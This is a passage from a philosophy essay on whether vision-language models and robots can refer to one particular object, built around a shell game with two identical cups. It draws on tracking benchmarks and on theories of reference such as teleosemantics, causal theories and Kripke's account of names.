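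Liu and Lee also prove that, if a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track five or more identical objects through videos of arbitrary length in one pass, without writing down intermediate steps. The proof concerns more objects and unlimited sequences, so it does not explain why models failed with three cups and five swaps. But writing down steps did help. A version of the model Molmo2 that learned to write out each object's path scored over 90% on the simulated games.

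The best models have since overtaken these results. In October 2026 Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, published the following percentages of correct answers, some of them recalculated from Liu and Lee's data:

| System | Simulated cups | Simulated cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 |
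| Molmo2, trained to write paths | 92.0 | 90.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a separate tracker | 100 | 100 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3% when the researchers mirrored the real videos left to right, so it had probably not memorised the answers. At least one vision-language model can therefore now follow one object among several that look the same. We cannot tell from the scores how GPT-6.1 does it. It may keep something like an index on each cup, or it may note each swap as it reasons and work out where the ball must be. A person could also find the ball this second way, by writing "left and middle, then middle and right", without following any cup continuously.

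### Following a thing and knowing which thing is meant

The language model Qwen3-VL-32B can interpret the question but loses track of the cup during the shuffle. It did much better with a separate tracker, SAM2.1, which can follow every cup but has no information about which one the question concerns. Yang and colleagues had the tracker number the cups, and asked the language model which number the ball was under just after someone hid it. The tracker then followed that cup to the end.

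With the same numbered cups, a smaller version of the model scored 100% on the simulated cup game when the researchers asked about the moment the ball was hidden, but only 28% when they asked where it was at the end. When they told the model correctly where the tracked cup had ended up and showed it the video again, its accuracy was only 38%, because its answers followed its own mistaken reading of the video.

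This division of labour resembles Levine's suggestion that a mental "this" selects one of several visual indexes. But dividing the work this way doesn't always help. GPT-6.1 scored only 71.0% on the real games when it had to rely on the tracker, which sometimes lost cups as hands crossed in front of them.

A tracker can end up on the right target without making much use of the words that describe it. *DISTRACT* (2026) describes a test of five trackers that accept a description such as "the player in white moving toward the basket". For three of them, changing the description made only small and inconsistent differences.

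Success at the shell game also does not extend to every kind of tracking. *TOC-Bench* (2026) found that models did far worse than humans on questions about real videos, such as how often an object disappears and in what order events happen. In the newer tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 answered 52.5% of these questions correctly, and 57.7% when given a timeline from the tracker. Guessing would give about 30%.

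Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, asked 1,500 questions about videos, such as how many pages someone turns or which basketball player took a shot. People scored 90.5%, while the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 44%. The researchers did not test GPT-6.1. Slowing the videos down hardly helped, but on some simpler tasks Gemini was almost perfect when it read a written list of the events instead of watching them. Its main difficulty was perceiving the events rather than reasoning about them.

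### Objects out of sight

Tracking an object often involves expecting it to still be there when it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for this expectation in V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. An encoder represents what is visible, and a predictor fills in the rest. Xie and Alanwar hid a moving ball and compared the prediction for the hidden region with two alternatives, one with the ball still there and one with it gone.

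For one version of the model, the prediction was at first closer to "still there" in 92% of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this had fallen to 0%. Results were better for a ball that had stopped moving, but across the three versions the prediction was still closer to "still there" in only 13 to 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view would have given 97 to 98%. The predictor retained some trace of the ball, but too little to tip the comparison towards "still there". For a moving ball, one version did better when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding scene, and it continued to predict the ball for 1.1 seconds.

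The failure comes from the training, not from a basic limit of the design. After 3,000 steps of extra training on simulated containers, the share of test scenes in which the predictor placed a ball in the box it had entered rose from 5% to 100%. A different kind of extra training, on ordinary videos with parts hidden for a time, taught the predictor to treat hidden objects as stationary. It continued to represent a hidden moving ball for longer, but after 0.8 seconds it usually placed the ball where it had last been visible, not further along its path.

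Standard test scores do not always reflect such differences. The training with containers raised V-JEPA 2's score on an intuitive physics test from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did similar training without containers, which did not produce the expectation about boxes.

### Robots that have to remember

A robot that loses track of a cup can pick up the wrong one. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are networks trained on images, language and robot movements to output motor commands. These models often receive only the current image or a few recent ones. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) created 90 simulated tasks, most of which hide something the robot needs to remember. They trained π0.5, a well-known model, on 14 of the tasks, giving it the current camera images but no memory of earlier ones.

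The robot system succeeded in 35% of attempts at a game with shuffled cups and 21% overall. On seven tasks that required a choice between equally likely objects, it succeeded 33 times in 140, while a robot that chose at random and then moved perfectly would succeed about 35 times. This is unsurprising, because the system cannot store what it saw. Cherepanov and colleagues also cite a study in which adding a memory to another model raised its success rate from 42 to 84% on five tasks it had practised, but only from 7 to 23% on 18 new tasks.

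Memory helps physical robots too. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that a robot that remembered past events succeeded in 75% of real shell games, and that a system without memory failed when the current view did not show how far the task had progressed. The robot system in *MemoryWAM* (2026) keeps the first and most recent frames of its video in full and compresses each frame in between from 120 vectors to 8. On simulated tasks that require memory, its success rate was about 70 percentage points higher than that of systems that relied on the present or the recent past.

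Unlike object files, these stored vectors summarise moments rather than objects. A robot could use the summaries to work out which cup hides the ball, as GPT-6.1 might by noting the swaps. Alternatively, the robot might have learned to keep a separate record for each cup. Researchers could not tell which method it used from its success rate alone. They would have to change the robot's internal record of one cup, as Assouel and colleagues changed position codes, and see whether the robot then followed the wrong cup after both had moved.

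## Whether robots and multimodal models stand in the reference relation

A woman points at the left-hand one of two identical white cups and tells a robot, "Pick that up." Before the robot moves, someone swaps the cups in full view of its camera, so the cup she meant is now on the right. What happens next depends on how the robot works:

- A *matching* robot turns her instruction into a description, "the white cup on the left", and picks up whatever fits it. It takes the wrong cup.
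- A *re-detecting* robot finds all the cups afresh in each camera image but keeps no record of which cup in one image is which in the next. When it has to reach, it has two equally good candidates and can only guess.
- An *indexing* robot opens a record for the cup when the woman points, and the record stays with that cup as it moves. The robot reaches to the right.

Only a small change separates re-detecting from indexing. If the re-detecting robot matched each cup to the nearest cup in the next image, and the cups never moved far between images, it would have an index.

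Only the indexing robot reliably does what the woman asked, but that does not settle whether any of its internal states are about the cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most detailed recent account of when an artificial system's states are about things, applying teleosemantics to neural networks.

### Information and selection

In the article they published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding:

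- *Information:* the state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to something in the world.
- *Selection:* a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

The second condition is there to allow for error. A footprint carries information about a foot, but nobody would call a smudged footprint mistaken.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a language model trained only on text can meet both conditions. People who have seen dogs write about dogs, so the text carries indirect information about dogs, just as most of us learn about quarks from books. Selection is harder to establish, because training seems to reward only predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. They call this the model's proximate function and argue that training can also give it ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs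 by predicting tokens.

Their main example is the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. The internal states that survive this training help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Grindrod objected that such a marginal stage of training could hardly determine whether a model's states have content. They reply that this stage need not explain the model's abilities, only what counts as success.

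Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without access to a board or the rules. It developed internal states that tracked whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in these states, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Games have fixed rules, however, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument may work only in limited domains.

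They also accept that an untrained network that happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained model would have no content. Like Swampman, it could begin to acquire content as soon as it started learning.

### Why cameras and bodies are not enough

If a text-only model can meet the conditions, cameras and bodies are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière use systems that have them to argue that they are not sufficient either.

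The model CLIP learns to match photographs with captions. They doubt that its states have the function of carrying information about dogs, because its training rewards only correct matches. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello-GPT. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, matching captions could select for states that track dogs. They could answer that the rules of Othello leave few shortcuts, whereas a network may match a caption about a dog by recognising grass. But this is only a difference of degree, and how large it is depends on the photographs.

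Many vision-language models connect a vision encoder to an already trained language model and train only the connection. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such a model inherits whatever referential grounding the language model already had, and the connection adds only sensorimotor grounding, which links words to pictures.

Their example of a body that adds nothing is SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and other components estimate which steps the robot can carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes the robot as the language model's "hands and eyes". But the language model does not learn from what the robot does. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes, so its states are still about whatever they were about before anyone connected it to a robot.

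Harnad rejected this approach in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a response to the first version of their paper. He still holds that a speaker must ground some words in the ability to recognise and handle things. He and his colleagues found that about a thousand such words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. He thinks that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", but that a model confined to text would not. This disagreement matters less to the case of the two cups than it might seem, because a robot cannot work out from the word "cup" alone which of two identical cups the woman means, however it learned the word.

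### Learning by acting

In vision-language-action models, unlike in SayCan, training on robot data changes the network itself. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language, the robot's joint positions, records of movements and task descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training preserves at least some of the models' internal states because those states lead the robot to actions with the right results. If so, a cup that causes such a state also helps determine whether the resulting action succeeds.

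This applies better to a robot that learns from its own successes and failures than to one that learns by copying. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes demonstrations, which show how a particular robot body can do a task, from the robot's own interactions, which show what it can do and what results. A model that learns to reproduce a demonstrator's movements gets no feedback on whether its own grasp would have worked. It could still meet the selection condition, because copying a reach towards a cup requires information about where the cup is. But its standard of success comes from other people, since success enters its training only through the successful attempts they recorded.

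### Borrowed success

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that this kind of borrowing defeats the case for language models. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world selects the frog's states according to the frog's own needs. A language model learns from text, and only the people who rate its answers are in contact with the world. Cojocariu grants that raters care about facts, but points out that the model receives only a number for how good they found a piece of text.

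The training need not select only for good text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The rater's score also depends on the facts, since a well-informed rater would have rewarded a different answer had the facts been different. When a trainer gives a guide dog biscuits for stopping at kerbs, the dog's states come to be about kerbs, not about the trainer's opinions. Cojocariu could reply that the dog already sees kerbs, whereas a language model has only the text. That reply is fair, but it relies on a different objection, about the causal link.

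The objection is that a language model's states have remote causes in the world but are not causally coupled to it. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when the fly disappears. Fires helped cause the model's states, because people who had seen fires wrote its training text, but no fire affects the model now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers have written.

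A settler could tell the model about the vacuum, so the model need not wait for new training. The example also counts against Coelho Mollo and Millière only if all reference needs a present link to its object, and people refer to Napoleon without one. But Cojocariu's distinction does matter for the demonstrative "that", and a robot with a working camera falls on the same side of it as the frog, because removing the cup changes the robot's state.

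Cojocariu doubts that adding a camera would help. Animals learn from a series of encounters, in one place at a time, with things that matter to them, whereas networks learn from large batches of data. A robot that learned from its own attempts would have such a series of encounters, but it is harder to say whether anything would matter to it. Cojocariu regards grounding as something organisms achieve in experience, so this part of the objection depends on the view that reference requires consciousness.

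### The designer's purposes

Another objection is that a machine's functions belong to the people who built it. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak gives the example of a PID controller, which can keep an oven at a set temperature by continually correcting any deviation. Engineers adjust the controller until it works, so they too select its internal states for guiding successful behaviour. Kryszak asks how a neural network differs, since a human judges the success in both cases.

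Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept without absurdity that the controller has a state about the oven's temperature, because they say that having content does not require a mind, understanding or consciousness. They could also distinguish choosing a goal from deciding what each state stands for. Frogs did not choose their goals either. In perceptual anchoring, engineers decide which hues count as "red", but nobody programmed the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to form codes for the positions of objects. Its designers set the measure of success, and training produced states that met it.

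This is a good answer to the objection that *all* the meaning comes from the designers. But what the states are about still depends on how success is measured, and a designer's measure may not depend on which cup the robot lifts.

### Borrowing a name and borrowing "that"

We can use the name "Napoleon" without having met him, and Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) uses Kripke's theory of names to argue that a language model can too. On Kripke's theory, someone gives a thing a name, other people pick the name up, and the chain of uses leads back to the thing. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as before. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that their design can take the place of this intention, because engineers build them to keep using words as they are used in the training texts. So, on Koch's view, when a model produces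 "Napoleon", the word refers to Napoleon. The claim covers names and terms for kinds of thing, and concerns what these words refer to, not what the model means by them.

Mitchell Green replied that language models do not use words exactly as people do. A training text might record someone referring to a beach ball in front of her and calling it red, which a model without perception cannot do. Green proposed explaining the models' words with J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, in which a speaker utters words with some sensitivity to their grammar. Someone might say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. Green holds that "mbwa" would still refer to dogs, whereas dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would contain no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings.

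Koch's further reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that phatic acts need intentions after all. A speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". If models lack intentions, as Green and Koch both assume, then models cannot perform phatic acts. As for the beach ball, the point of Kripke's theory is that people can name things they could not recognise.

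Koch is right about names, but Green's example shows that a model can't borrow the reference of "that" in the same way. The training texts use "that" for beach balls, bridges and arguments, and no chain of uses ties the word to any one of them. A model can inherit only what Kaplan called the word's character, the rule that determines its object on each occasion of use. To apply the rule to the woman's instruction, the robot needs a link to the cup, either its own or one that another part of the system supplies.

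Richer knowledge of language would not remove this need. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that reference depends on a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions and corrections through which speakers converge on a thing. This helps explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. But the profiles of the two cups differ only in where each cup is and where it has been.

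### A photograph and a live camera

Suppose the robot's camera freezes just before the swap, and the robot keeps using the last image. That image still shows the cup the woman meant, rather than an identical cup behind some other counter, because light reflected from the cup she meant produced it. Cojocariu uses a photograph of a cat to argue that an excellent causal link and a faithful likeness do not amount to reference. That seems correct, but a photograph's causal history can still determine which individual it shows, even when a description would fit another equally well.

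A robot working from a frozen image cannot track a cup, because its state stays the same when the two cups change places or someone takes both away. With a live camera, its state changes as the cup moves, and the robot may be able to correct a mistake when its hand closes on nothing.

A vision-language model given a photograph of two cups is in much the same position as the robot with the frozen camera. It may correctly report that the left-hand cup is chipped, but it could not tell if the cups had since changed places. Evans's television viewer could at least follow the footballer for a whole match, which a single photograph does not allow. A model that receives live video could follow the cup, but without a body it could not move to get a better view or work out how to reach the cup, which Evans thought important.

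### What each robot's state is about

On a purely causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. The cup the woman meant caused the matching robot to form its description, but after the swap the other cup fits the description and guides the arm. The re-detecting robot has a new state for each cup in each image, and nothing makes any two of these states about the same cup. Only the indexing robot has a single record continuously linked to one cup.

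But suppose the record switches to the other cup as the two pass each other. That cup now causes the record to change, so a simple causal theory implies that the record is about that cup and that the robot has made no mistake. Devitt might say instead that the record partially refers to each cup, as he does about the case where someone sees one tree while touching another.

A teleosemantic theory can count the slip as an error, but only if selection favoured staying with one cup. Suppose engineers trained the indexing robot on tasks where any white cup, including the twin, would do. The training would not have favoured records that stay with one cup over records that drift, and following the right cup would be a useful side effect. If the training had included look-alikes and treated lifting the wrong one as a failure, the slip would be an error by the robot's own standard, not just the woman's.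 Engineers might also give the robot this function directly, by building in a tracker whose purpose is to follow individual things. Two robots could therefore behave identically in this test and still differ in what their states are about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions concern representation in general, but together they can explain how a record is about one particular cup. Selection gives the record the general function of tracking whatever object caused it to be opened, and the causal link determines that the object is this cup. Both are needed, because the cup may have been made after training ended, so selection alone could not pick it out, and a causal link alone would not make it an error for the record to drift to another object.

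Evans would ask whether the robot knows which cup it is dealing with. After the swap, the matching robot would confidently go to the wrong cup. The re-detecting robot can locate both cups but cannot tell which one the woman meant. The indexing robot can find the right cup, but if it uses its record only to steer the arm, that record is as limited as a beaver's tail slap.

The robot would come closer to meeting Evans's Generality Constraint if it could also use the record to consider whether that cup is chipped, would fit in the cupboard or was on the left a moment ago. It should also give up the claim that the cup is empty when it looks inside and finds tea. Evans's demand for a conception of public space is harder to apply. A robot with a map of the building could locate the cup on it, but a map does not have the structure of a thought.

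Campbell and Smithies would deny that any of the three robots has a demonstrative thought unless it consciously experiences the cup, and the swap does not test for that. Dickie would ask about the indexing robot's beliefs and needs instead. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the record can be about the cup without being anyone's thought. Similarly, the visual systems of people who could not see the flickering rectangles may have represented shapes that those people had no thoughts about.

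### Which part of the robot refers

A robot might use a language model to work out which cup the woman means, a separate tracker to follow the cup, and a controller to move the arm. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a process that extends over time. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories.

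The example of the two cups makes this suggestion plausible. The tracker follows the right cup but does not use the words "chipped" or "empty". The language model can use those words, but if it receives only the label "cup 2", it relies on the tracker to pick out the cup, much as the friend on the telephone relied on the woman in the kitchen.

However, it doesn't follow that only the tracker refers to the cup. We say that a woman sees and thinks about a cup, although different parts of her brain track it and reason about it. The case for treating the robot as a single thinker would be strongest if its components had learned together, so that success with the cup shaped both the tracking and the use of the label. SayCan's components did not learn this way, which supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that the body adds nothing to the content of the *language model*, but leaves open whether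 the whole system can refer to a cup when the language model alone cannot.

### What robots do now

Some developers train robots to turn instructions into locations. In *ST4VLA*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) first use web and robot data to teach a vision-language model to mark targets in images with points, boxes and trajectories. They then use this spatial knowledge to guide how the robot learns to move. A point on the left-hand cup is a good answer to "which one?" at that moment, but the point will be on the wrong cup after the swap unless something moves it along with the cup. A robot that worked out a new point from every image, with no memory of the last one, would be a re-detecting robot.

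*VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that robot models perform better when they start from a vision-language model than when they learn from scratch. But the vision-language model's general ability does not reliably predict how well the robot will perform. In some test environments, the older model Kosmos led to better results than Qwen2.5-VL. So even if a robot model inherits states that are about cups, those states may have little influence on what the arm does.

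Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested robot models on altered versions of their tasks, such as ones with a different scene layout. Performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to failures in tracking and in connecting words with the scene, and to reliance on accidental regularities. For instance, if the cup was always in the same place during training, a robot could succeed by reaching for that place. Training would then have selected a state because it guided the arm there, whether or not the state carried any information about the cup.

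Robots can now track swapped cups, at least to the extent that one with a memory has won most of its shell games with real cups. Such a robot does not have to keep an index. It could start with the description "the cup on the left", notice the swap and change the description to "the cup on the right". It would be revising its descriptions to keep track of one particular cup. If training selected the revisions for doing that, then by the teleosemantic standard the robot's state could be about that cup, just as it would be with an index.
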